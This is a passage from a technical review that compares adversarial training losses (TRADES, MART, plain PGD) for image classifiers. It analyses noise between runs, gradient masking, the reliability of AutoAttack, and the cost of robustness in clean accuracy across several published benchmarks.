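| KL divergence | 48.53 | 51.91 | 56.89 | 59.45 |
| Margin | 48.79 | 51.28 | 55.18 | 57.82 |

The TRADES loss gives higher robust accuracy than the plain loss in all six pairs, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Without extra data, the KL attack lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points with the plain loss and by 0.9 points with the TRADES loss. The 1.11-point lead of standard TRADES therefore combines a 1.96-point gain from its training loss with a 0.85-point drop from its attack.

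The KL attack probably reduces robustness because it doesn't use the label. If the network misclassifies an image, the perturbation that changes its prediction most may even move it towards the right class. A network trained with the plain loss on these images is therefore trained on easier examples. Consistent with this, its clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21% as robustness fell.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained a ResNet-18 with the same combination of KL attack and plain loss and got the same pattern. Replacing the cross-entropy attack with the KL attack lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 46.34% to 44.77% and raised clean accuracy from 83.83% to 87.55%. They still describe the KL attack as more effective, based on a composite score that counts clean accuracy, training time and the gap between training and test results as well as robust accuracy.

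These results fit poorly with the theory behind TRADES. Under its theorem, the attack should target the consistency term, but without extra data the best combination used a cross-entropy attack.

The exact form of the consistency term may not matter much either. In *PRBench*, clean logit pairing, which uses squared distance and a cross-entropy attack, reached 49.05% under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES at 48.99%. These are single runs on a small network, but they suggest that the benefit comes from adding a penalty on changed predictions to a separate clean loss, and that KL divergence is one of several penalties that work.

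### Seed noise and sampling noise

Two runs of the same method give different results because they start from different random weights and use different batch orders. Gowal and colleagues trained the plain PGD baseline ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.23 points without extra data and 0.25 with it. For TRADES and MART, they report only the better of two runs.

Reporting the better of two runs makes a method look slightly stronger than it is. If Gowal and colleagues had chosen by test accuracy, the better run would be about 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.13 points, above the method's average. They chose by validation accuracy, which is a noisier guide, so the true bias is smaller. Subtracting the full 0.13 points still leaves TRADES 0.98 points ahead.

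If TRADES runs vary as much as plain PGD runs, the difference between one TRADES run and the average of ten plain runs has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, and the lead is four times that. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The true value could be as high as 0.42 points, which would make the lead only about two standard deviations.

By the same reasoning, TRADES's lead with extra data is more than three standard deviations, while MART's deficit of 0.16 points is well within the noise. The noise also makes it hard to tell which attack works best with TRADES. Cross-entropy was ahead by 0.85 points without extra data, and KL divergence was ahead by 0.47 points with it.

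The choice of test images adds a second kind of noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of them, and another 10,000 photographs of the same classes would give a somewhat different score. For a network with a true robust accuracy $p$ near 51%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

If researchers tested two networks on separate sets of this size, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.7 points, so a lead of 1.11 points would be weak evidence.

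But both networks are tested on the same images, and many images are easy or hard for both. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the TRADES network withstands the attack, and $c$ the number on which only the plain PGD network does. The lead is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Images on which both networks succeed or both fail count toward neither $b$ nor $c$, which removes the noise from how many easy images the test set happens to contain.

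If the two networks disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, a lead of 1.11 points means that TRADES alone succeeds on about 556 and plain PGD training alone on about 444. The standard error is then 0.32 points, and the lead is 3.5 times as large. If they disagree on 2,000, the standard error is 0.45 points and the lead is 2.5 times as large. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about half of all images, and the standard error would be 0.7 points, as with separate test sets.

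Gowal and colleagues' tables contain only totals, so readers cannot work out $b$ and $c$. Lee and Chung's results suggest substantial overlap, at least on training images, since all 60 of their ResNet-18 networks, trained with six different methods, failed on the same 5,217 images. Researchers could easily settle this by publishing which test images each network gets right under attack.

With 1,000 disagreements, the two kinds of noise add up to about 0.4 points, a cautious estimate because adding them counts some of the variation twice. After the deduction for choosing the better run, the TRADES lead is about two and a half times that. One such comparison would leave some doubt, but Pang and colleagues found leads of 1.0 and 1.6 points on larger networks with different code, so chance is unlikely to explain all of these leads.

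### Other CIFAR-10 comparisons in shared code

Several other groups have trained plain PGD, TRADES and MART side by side on CIFAR-10, usually as baselines in studies of something else. The groups differ most in how they chose each method's settings.

*PRBench* mainly benchmarks probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays the same after a random change to the input, but it also reports AutoAttack accuracy. It uses the settings from the MART paper's main comparison, including the weight decay of 3.5 × 10⁻³, and the default loss weights of 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART on every dataset. It does not tune settings separately for each method.

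Robey came closest to tuning the methods equally. He chose all hyperparameters and each method's checkpoint by accuracy on held-out validation images under a PGD attack. But he tested with PGD-20, so he tuned and tested the methods against much the same attack.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), the basis for another chapter of Robey's thesis, fixed the weight at 5 for both TRADES and MART. It selected checkpoints using validation images and included APGD among its tests.

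Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, studied whether a period of ordinary training should come before adversarial training. They trained all their baselines with the Adam optimiser at one learning rate and tested the final checkpoints. They don't report any tuning for individual methods, or the weight they used for TRADES.

The table shows each lead over plain PGD training in percentage points.

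| Comparison | Settings tuned per method | Test attack | Plain PGD accuracy | TRADES lead | MART lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey | Yes, against PGD | PGD-20 | 48.1 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| *Non-Zero-Sum Game*, best checkpoint | No | APGD | 44.36 | −1.02 | +0.64 |
| *PRBench* | No | AutoAttack | 46.34 | +2.65 | +0.60 |
| *Ignition Phase* | No | AutoAttack | 36.23 | −16.62 | −3.96 |

The last row shows most clearly that identical settings don't guarantee a fair test. TRADES reached only 19.61% there, about 30 points below its score in *PRBench*. A result that low suggests a fault in the set-up or a badly chosen weight rather than a weakness of the loss. Plain PGD training also did poorly. Adam is one likely cause, since it lowered Pang and colleagues' score by 5.7 points at the one learning rate they tried. Another may be the networks, which came from a standard library with only the last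 layer changed. The library's ResNets shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height before the main layers, which suits large photographs better than 32 × 32 images.

TRADES's deficit in the *Non-Zero-Sum Game* row also deserves little weight, because the APGD results look unreliable. The final plain PGD checkpoint kept 42.62% accuracy under APGD but only 39.90% under PGD-10, so APGD, supposedly the stronger attack, missed many adversarial examples that PGD-10 found. Under PGD-40, the same TRADES network led by 1.85 points, though APGD may have found weaknesses in it that PGD-40 missed.

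*PRBench* has the largest lead for TRADES, 2.65 points, but part of it may come from overfitting late in training. Its description of the training doesn't mention early stopping. Plain PGD training's accuracy on attacked images was 25.0 points higher in training than in testing, compared with 16.1 for TRADES and 17.4 for MART. The 2.65-point lead also falls between TRADES's leads at the best and last checkpoints (1.71 and 5.44) in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training*, which used the same network and weight decay. MART's lead of 0.60 points is less than twice the noise expected between two single runs.

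Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench* also gives a theoretical explanation for the smaller train–test gap of methods like TRADES. They analyse a loss of the same form as adversarial logit pairing and derive an upper bound on the gap that depends on $\nu$, the largest distance that any allowed change to the input can create between the clean and attacked predictions. If a well-chosen penalty makes $\nu$ small enough, the term that drives robust overfitting may fall below its value for plain PGD training, but a badly chosen penalty raises that term.

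The explanation can't be complete, because their combination of KL attack and plain loss has no penalty and still had a gap of only 14.6 points. A small gap also doesn't guarantee robustness. Adversarial logit pairing had the smallest gap, at 8.4 points, but was slightly less robust than TRADES and about ten points less accurate on clean images.

Robey found TRADES and MART both somewhat more than a point ahead of plain PGD training, which agrees best with the results of Gowal and colleagues. His own method, DALE, minimises the loss on attacked images while keeping the clean loss below a limit, and adjusts the balance between the two during training. DALE reached 51.7% accuracy under PGD-20, 3.6 points above plain PGD training. He tried eleven limits and reported results for three of them, alongside a single setting for each baseline.

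Results for plain PGD differed between two chapters of Robey's thesis almost as much as results differed between losses. A ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD kept 48.1% accuracy under PGD-20 in one chapter but only 46.74% under the weaker PGD-10 in the other. Settings other than the loss therefore shifted the baseline by at least 1.36 points, about the size of TRADES's lead.

### A benchmark of fast methods

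Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared methods that replace the usual multi-step attack in training with one that needs less computation, most often a single-step attack. They did not include TRADES or MART, but their benchmark is one of the more careful attempts at a shared pipeline. On CIFAR-10, every method used a ResNet-18, 100 epochs, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a checkpoint chosen on 1,000 validation images. Each ran with three random seeds, and the two versions of plain PGD training had standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.15 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao held the general training settings constant and report no search for the best settings for each method.

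The two versions of plain PGD training gave very different results. Only one of them averaged the network's weights over training, although the text says that every method did.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| Plain PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| LIET (single-step) | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
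| NuAT (single-step, with a consistency penalty) | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |

Of the 19 fast methods, 15 beat the first baseline on CIFAR-10 and none beat the second. A researcher could present most of these methods as an improvement on plain PGD training or as an approximation to it that takes less compute, depending on the baseline.

Three codebases give different results for plain PGD under nominally the same setup. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pang and colleagues report 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, *PRBench* reports 46.34%, and Pan and Yao report 44.33% or 50.49%. The range is 6.2 points, more than twice TRADES's largest lead in any of the AutoAttack comparisons above. Comparing a loss from one codebase with a PGD baseline from another could therefore make either one look better.

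### Other datasets, networks and kinds of data

The ranking is less certain on datasets other than CIFAR-10. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training*, the leads of TRADES and MART with early stopping almost vanished on CIFAR-100 but were larger on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Robey found that TRADES led plain PGD training by 0.9 points and MART led it by 0.4 under PGD-10, while the TRADES paper had found TRADES and plain PGD training tied.

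Gowal and colleagues also trained networks for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but neither set of results shows whether TRADES beats plain PGD training. The CIFAR-100 networks used TRADES, and there is no matching plain PGD run. On SVHN, a plain PGD baseline reached 50.08%, compared with 56.83% for their own recipe on the same WRN-28-10. That recipe combined TRADES with weight averaging and a different activation function, so the 6.75-point gap can't be attributed to the loss alone.

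Pan and Yao's results for NuAT show that a method's ranking on one dataset may not hold on another. Like TRADES, NuAT penalises differences between predictions on nearby images. It was the best fast method on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was 12.5 points behind plain PGD training with weight averaging. Its CIFAR-100 results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. These results are weak evidence about TRADES itself, which uses a multi-step attack, but they suggest that researchers should retune a consistency penalty when they change datasets.

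Researchers seldom retune the TRADES and MART weights for each dataset or radius. *PRBench* covers seven datasets and ten architectures, including vision transformers and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and uses weights of 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART throughout, although it adjusts the weights of the two logit-pairing methods for some datasets. *SORA* keeps the TRADES weight at 6 in all its experiments. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses the same two defaults even when it fine-tunes a pre-trained EfficientNet-B2 or halves the radius to 4/255. If the best weight depends on the dataset or the radius, comparisons like these understate how well TRADES and MART can perform.

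The best evidence on vision transformers is still *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which found TRADES and plain PGD training about equal when fine-tuning attention-based networks. *Ignition Phase* also trained a small vision transformer, but only with plain PGD training, and suggests that the network's weak results may partly reflect a lack of tuning for that architecture. None of the shared-code comparisons above includes the full ImageNet dataset, where a single adversarial training run takes far more compute.

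Adding 500,000 images to Gowal and colleagues' pipeline raised robust accuracy by more than seven points but hardly changed TRADES's lead. If TRADES helped only by limiting overfitting, its lead should have shrunk, because a larger training set is harder to memorise. MART's advantage disappeared with the extra images. The added images were real photographs with machine-generated labels, and synthetic images might give different results.

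Leaderboards offer only indirect evidence about which loss is better. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES when they set new records for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020, reaching 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it. By 2023, the best network listed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* had reached 70.69%. Pan and Yao point out that leading entries now differ in architecture and training schedule, and that some rely on hundreds of millions of generated images, so they excluded all outside data from their own benchmark. A winning entry shows which loss its developers preferred, but measuring how much that loss contributed would require training a second network on the same generated images with plain PGD.

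## How much of the gain depends on the test attack

MART beat plain PGD training by 8.0 points under PGD-20 in its original paper, but by only 1.1 points under stronger attacks in Gowal and colleagues' pipeline. Other settings also differed, so the change in attack may not explain the whole drop. Gowal and colleagues also tested a single network, a WRN-70-16 they had trained with MART and extra data, under both PGD-20 and their full set of attacks. Its accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under the full set, so at least ten points of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of PGD-20.

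They call this an extreme case and say that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking. Researchers can introduce masking unintentionally, because many changes that seem likely to improve a loss also change the gradients that test attacks rely on.

### How a loss can mislead an attack

PGD chooses each step from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image. Croce and Hein give a formula for this gradient that is equivalent to

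$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that softmax computes from the scores, and $y$ is the correct class. Each term raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, and its weight is that wrong class's probability.

If the network is extremely confident, the whole gradient can round to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy was 79.67% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy component and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before computing the gradient made PGD far more effective.

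Very low confidence causes a different problem. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1, its strongest rival 0.9 and the other eight classes 0. Softmax then gives the correct class a probability of 20.6%, the rival 18.7% and the other eight a combined 60.7%. The rival is the only class close to overtaking the correct one, but it gets less than a quarter of the weight that the formula puts on wrong classes, so PGD is mostly directed at classes that are unlikely to win. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes none of the network's decisions, but it gives the rival 99.9% of that weight.

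Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, shows how much a measured gain can depend on the test attack. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-34-10 networks with and without strong smoothing (a parameter of 0.5). With plain PGD training, smoothing raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under a stronger attack of their own design, accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.54%. A paper that tested only with PGD could have reported a 5.8-point gain that disappears under the stronger attack. With ordinary training on clean images, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at 0%.

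Milder smoothing does less harm. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on the same architecture, smoothing with a parameter of 0.4 raised accuracy by 1.0 points under PGD-10 and 0.5 points under AutoAttack, so about half of the PGD-10 gain remained under AutoAttack.

### Imbalanced gradients and MART

Ma and colleagues trace many of these failures to what they call imbalanced gradients. An attack succeeds when the highest wrong-class score, $z_{\max}$, exceeds the correct class's score, $z_y$. It can therefore try to increase the margin $z_{\max} - z_y$ by raising $z_{\max}$, lowering $z_y$ or doing both. On some networks, raising $z_{\max}$ and lowering $z_y$ require opposite changes to the image, and the term with the larger gradient determines the step even if following it doesn't lead to a misclassification.

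Ma and colleagues' toy example has a single input at 0, which the attack may move anywhere between −2 and 2. Lowering the correct class's score has the steeper gradient and moves the input towards 2, where the classifier is still right. Raising the rival class's score has a weaker gradient and moves the input towards −2, where the classifier is wrong. An attack on the margin between the two scores therefore moves the input to 2 and fails. Their attack, margin decomposition, avoids this by attacking the two scores separately before attacking the margin.

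Ma and colleagues tested 17 networks and classed a network as susceptible if margin decomposition lowered its accuracy by over 2 points more than the best of four other single attacks did. Six networks met this criterion, but MART did not, with a difference of 1.40 points. MART's gradients were more imbalanced than those of two of the six, but they warn that their measure of imbalance describes the gradients at the start of an attack and does not predict how much an attack will miss.

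MART's ranking still changed a lot depending on the test attack. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the networks. PGD here means 100 steps with five restarts, which is already much more thorough than PGD-20.

| Network | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 55.84 | 51.50 | 50.94 |
| Plain PGD training, early-stopped | 55.80 | 52.94 | 52.34 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 52.74 | 52.54 |

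MART has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. The networks come from different codebases, so this ranking is weak evidence about which loss is best under matched settings. Within each row, though, the network stays the same, and accuracy falls between the first and last columns by 4.9 points for MART, 3.5 for plain PGD training and 2.4 for TRADES.

No experiment here isolates the part of MART that causes the larger drop, but the margin term in its loss is a plausible candidate. This term penalises whichever wrong class has the highest probability, which tends to make the wrong classes' probabilities more equal. Ma and colleagues blame the same effect for the imbalance they found in MMA and in networks trained with label smoothing.

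### Why MART's own checks missed it

Wang and colleagues checked MART for gradient masking with SPSA and with attacks transferred from another network, and neither did better than PGD. Both checks are good at detecting missing or random gradients, because an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients should do better than PGD if PGD fails for that reason.

Imbalanced gradients, by contrast, are accurate but lead the attack in a poor direction. SPSA estimates the slope of a loss by making small changes to the input and comparing the outputs, so if it uses the same loss as PGD, it estimates the same misleading slope. Transferred attacks often fail on a robust network, whether or not it masks gradients, because their images come from a network with different flaws.

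Ma and colleagues showed this on four other defences with severe imbalance, all of which passed five standard checks for masking, including SPSA and transfer. On one of them, adversarial interpolation, PGD succeeded on 27.5% of images, SPSA on 24.8% and transferred attacks on 10.9%, a pattern that shows no sign of masking. Yet margin decomposition cut the network's accuracy to 45%, from 73% under PGD. When SPSA used the decomposed losses, its success rate rose to 40.3%, which confirms that the choice of loss was the obstacle. Adding computation helped much less. A 400-step PGD attack with 100 restarts lowered accuracy by under two points.

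They didn't repeat these checks on MART, so applying the explanation to it is an inference. The inference fits the evidence, since MART passed the same checks and its accuracy then fell under attacks that use other losses.

### Changing the attack used in training

Changing the training attack can have the same effect as changing the loss. Gowal and colleagues compared networks trained with three different attacks, testing them both with PGD-40 on the margin and with their stronger combination of attacks. The table gives both results for the networks trained with extra data.

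| Training loss | Training attack | PGD-40 | Stronger attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 61.46 | 58.41 | 3.05 |
| Plain | KL divergence | 59.49 | 56.89 | 2.60 |
| Plain | Margin | 61.53 | 55.18 | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 61.25 | 58.98 | 2.27 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 61.11 | 59.45 | 1.66 |
| TRADES | Margin | 61.37 | 57.82 | 3.55 |

Training with the plain loss and a margin attack gives the highest accuracy under PGD-40 but the lowest under the stronger attacks. PGD-40 closely resembles the training attack, so the network may have become more robust to that attack than to others. Without extra data, the same combination again had the highest accuracy under PGD-40 (54.72%), and its accuracy fell by 5.93 points under the stronger attacks.

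This experiment shows that margin-based training can mask gradients and that the TRADES loss reduces the problem, since the drop for margin attacks is nearly three points smaller with TRADES. The experiment doesn't reproduce MART, which maximizes cross-entropy in its training attack and uses a margin term only when updating the weights.

Friendly adversarial training, the method from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, weakens the training attack by stopping PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. It allows a few more steps as training goes on. Pang and colleagues tried three schedules for adding those steps, using a ResNet-18 and otherwise identical settings.

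| Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten steps | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Extra step at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Extra step at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Extra step at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

Under PGD-10, the method appears to gain three to four points of clean accuracy while losing less than one point of robustness. Under AutoAttack, it loses 1.9 to 2.5 points of robustness. The most robust of the three schedules is the second under PGD-10 but the first under AutoAttack. A researcher who tuned the schedule with PGD-10 would therefore have lost another half point of robustness under AutoAttack, although a difference that small between single runs could be chance.

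MMA and sensible adversarial training also stop the attack early. MMA stops when the network misclassifies the example, and sensible adversarial training stops at a chosen loss level. Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients in both. They argue that these stopping rules push a network towards a particular pattern of scores, which may also explain the friendly method's results.

### Geometry-aware reweighting

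*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a method that weights each training image by how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it. A low count suggests that the image lies close to the decision boundary, so the method gives it a larger weight in the loss. Images that take many steps get little weight. The weights average one, and they are all equal early in training, when the boundary is still too rough for the counts to be informative.

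Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 53.76% under PGD-20, about seven points above the 46.73% for plain PGD training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the method on CIFAR-10 alone and repeated the test, multiplying the network's scores by a constant during the attack. With a factor of 10, accuracy fell to 43.89%.

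The same factor made the attack weaker on the other two networks tested. Accuracy rose from 46.73% under the ordinary attack to 52.61% for plain PGD training, and from 46.79% to 68.63% for friendly training. A fair comparison therefore uses each method's lowest accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues also ran a 40-step attack with five restarts. Using whichever scaling made that attack stronger on each network, they measured 46.08% for plain PGD training and 43.27% for the reweighted method, which went from leading by seven points to trailing by nearly three.

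They attribute the drop to stronger gradients after scaling. But PGD steps use only the gradient's sign, so a larger gradient matters only where it had rounded to zero. The ten-class calculation above suggests instead that, if reweighting leaves the scores close together, multiplying them directs the attack at the highest-scoring wrong class. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered the network's accuracy, as we would expect if the problem was the attack's direction.

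Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, and the case is less clear for the version of the reweighting method trained with extra data. That version had a published AutoAttack accuracy of 59%, about the same as the 59.53% of RST, which uses the TRADES loss. Even this result shows no visible improvement over TRADES from reweighting.

### When TRADES masks gradients

TRADES can also cause gradient masking, but only under some settings. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with different random seeds and compared their accuracy under PGD-10 and Square Attack, the component of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs at a constant learning rate of 0.1.

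| β | CIFAR-100, batch of 128 | CIFAR-100, batch of 256 | CIFAR-100, batch of 512 | CIFAR-10, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

A small β, small batches, a large number of classes and a high learning rate each made instability more likely. With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero.

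At the middle setting, whether a run was stable depended only on the random seed. Unstable runs averaged higher accuracy than stable ones under PGD-10 (27.6% versus 24.4%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (12.9% versus 20.1%). Training several TRADES networks and keeping the one with the best PGD accuracy would therefore tend to select an unstable one, and tuning β against PGD carries the same risk.

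Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of the loss. The inner attack increases the KL divergence between predictions on clean and attacked images, while the weight update reduces it. The update can do this by making the network more robust, or by making its loss surface so jagged that a ten-step attack no longer finds the images that fool it. In an unstable run, training accuracy was briefly higher on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack was raising accuracy instead of lowering it. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the same epoch, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed steady.

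To detect the problem during training, they measure how far an attack is from converging:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S}\,\big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\big\rangle.$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The quantity estimates how much the loss $\ell$ could still rise if its slope stayed the same across $S$. It is near zero when the attack has converged and increases sharply when the loss surface becomes jagged.

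Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. When the measure exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, Li and colleagues provoke such an update by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches. They also never select a checkpoint above the threshold. With the same seeds as the unstable runs, the repaired networks averaged 24.5% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the stable ones.

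These results give little reason to doubt the usual CIFAR-10 comparisons, which use β = 6 and reduce the learning rate during training. When Li and colleagues added learning-rate reductions on CIFAR-100, all three runs with β = 1 were unstable, but the three runs with β = 3 and the three with β = 6 were stable. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released also shows no sign of the problem, since its accuracy was higher under the gradient-free Square Attack (59.43%) than under any gradient attack in AutoAttack.

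### Published scores and AutoAttack scores

*AutoAttack*, the page that accompanies Croce and Hein's (2020) code, lists published robust accuracies beside AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 models, including some trained with the loss variants and their baselines.

| Method | Published | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| Plain PGD training, early-stopped (Rice and colleagues) | 58 | 53.42 | 4.58 |
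| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 54.36 | 53.51 | 0.85 |
| MMA | 47.18 | 41.44 | 5.74 |
| RST (extra data) | 62.5 | 59.53 | 2.97 |
| MART (extra data) | 65.04 | 56.29 | 8.75 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23 | 34.22 | 23.01 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |

The last three methods had published scores at least ten points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but all three score below it under AutoAttack, so the test attack accounts for their entire gain. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both use label smoothing.

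MART's published lead over RST with extra data also reverses under AutoAttack, where RST is 3.2 points ahead. The exact size of MART's drop is uncertain because the network tested with AutoAttack may not be the one reported in the MART paper. Its clean accuracy is 87.50%, while the paper reports 86.30%. RST's lead is consistent with Gowal and colleagues' matched runs, in which TRADES beat MART by 1.2 points with extra data.

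By contrast, TRADES had a published lead of 9.4 points over Mądry and colleagues' network, and the lead is still 9.0 points under AutoAttack. A weak test therefore explains almost none of it. Most of the lead came from differences in how the two networks were trained, such as when training stopped.

Weak tests can even hide an advantage of TRADES. In Gowal and colleagues' runs without extra data, TRADES and plain PGD training had nearly the same accuracy under PGD-40 (53.85% and 53.87%), and TRADES led by 1.1 points only under the stronger attacks. With extra data, TRADES was 0.35 points behind under PGD-40 and 1.04 points ahead under the stronger attacks. On MNIST, the TRADES paper had found the two methods tied under a 40-step attack, but Croce and Hein measured 92.81% for the released TRADES network and 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

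### Whether AutoAttack is enough

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. A stronger test might change the ranking of the losses again.

The available evidence suggests that a stronger attack than AutoAttack would not change the comparison between the main losses. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four components with versions of margin decomposition. The new ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.05 points more than AutoAttack did for MART, 0.03 for TRADES and 0.04 for early-stopped plain PGD training. The largest change for any of the 17 networks was 0.40 points, for feature scattering. On the leading entries in RobustBench, adding another strong attack changed the result by 0.06 points or less. These differences are far smaller than the disputed leads of one to two points.

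Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that TRADES beat plain PGD training under a different attack, A³.

AutoAttack is less reliable for unusual defences. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench: those whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices when classifying an image, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. These designs often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness, and testing them properly takes an attack built for the particular defence. None of the exclusions applies to TRADES or MART, which change only how a standard network is trained. RobustBench also accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy for each network beside the AutoAttack figure.

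The unstable TRADES runs show why it matters which attacks a test includes. In one run, the most effective gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.85%, Square Attack reduced it to 12.15%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 10.42%. A test without Square Attack, like the one Gowal and colleagues used, would have given a much higher estimate of robust accuracy. Because the gradient attacks were so ineffective, the true figure may be even lower than 10.42%.

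Croce and colleagues raise the concern that some attacks may have become specialised to a few networks, mainly the released ones from Mądry and colleagues and from the TRADES paper, because researchers have tested new attacks on them so often. A newer loss could then look more robust only because nobody has developed attacks on networks trained with it.

Other critics question whether AutoAttack is a representative test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that other existing attacks do better than AutoAttack once a simple detector screens the inputs. This matters for systems that use a detector, but comparisons between losses normally don't include one.

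Weaker test attacks don't always give misleading results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested image classifiers trained and designed in several ways, using both AutoAttack and its own mix of one-step attacks and PGD. Only two set-ups showed gains under the mix but not under AutoAttack, and those differences were not statistically significant. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when a new method changes the loss, the example weights or the training attack, as nearly every proposed improvement on plain PGD training does.

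## What the gain costs in clean accuracy

TRADES remains about one point more robust than plain PGD training under strong attacks, but it labels fewer unaltered images correctly. In the pipeline of Gowal and colleagues, TRADES gained 1.1 points of robustness, while its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower (82.74%, against 84.85% for plain PGD training). MART gained about as much robustness and lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Plain PGD training can also give up clean accuracy for robustness, for example with a larger training radius. TRADES is therefore a better method only if it is more robust than plain PGD training at the same clean accuracy.

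### Trade-off curves and dominance

Each trained network is a point on a graph with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other. Changing a setting such as β moves the point, and a range of values traces a trade-off curve. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. To extend the idea to a method $M$ with adjustable settings $s$, let

$$R_M(a) = \max_s \{\mathrm{robust}(M,s) : \mathrm{clean}(M,s) \ge a\}$$

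be the best robust accuracy that $M$ can reach while keeping clean accuracy at $a$ or above. Method $M$ dominates method $N$ if $R_M(a)$ is never below $R_N(a)$ and is higher for some $a$. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the user needs.

Most papers report one point per method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* trains all three methods on a ResNet-18 in one codebase and averages three runs. The table shows how each method differs from plain PGD training, in percentage points, with AutoAttack as the test. In the ℓ₂ rows, the attack is limited by the straight-line size of its whole change to the input.

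| Dataset and limit | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust | MART, clean | MART, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −3.25 | +0.88 | −4.99 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −1.17 | −0.51 | −6.73 | −0.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ℓ∞ | +0.43 | −0.47 | −6.62 | +0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | −3.77 | −0.43 | −3.67 | −0.08 |
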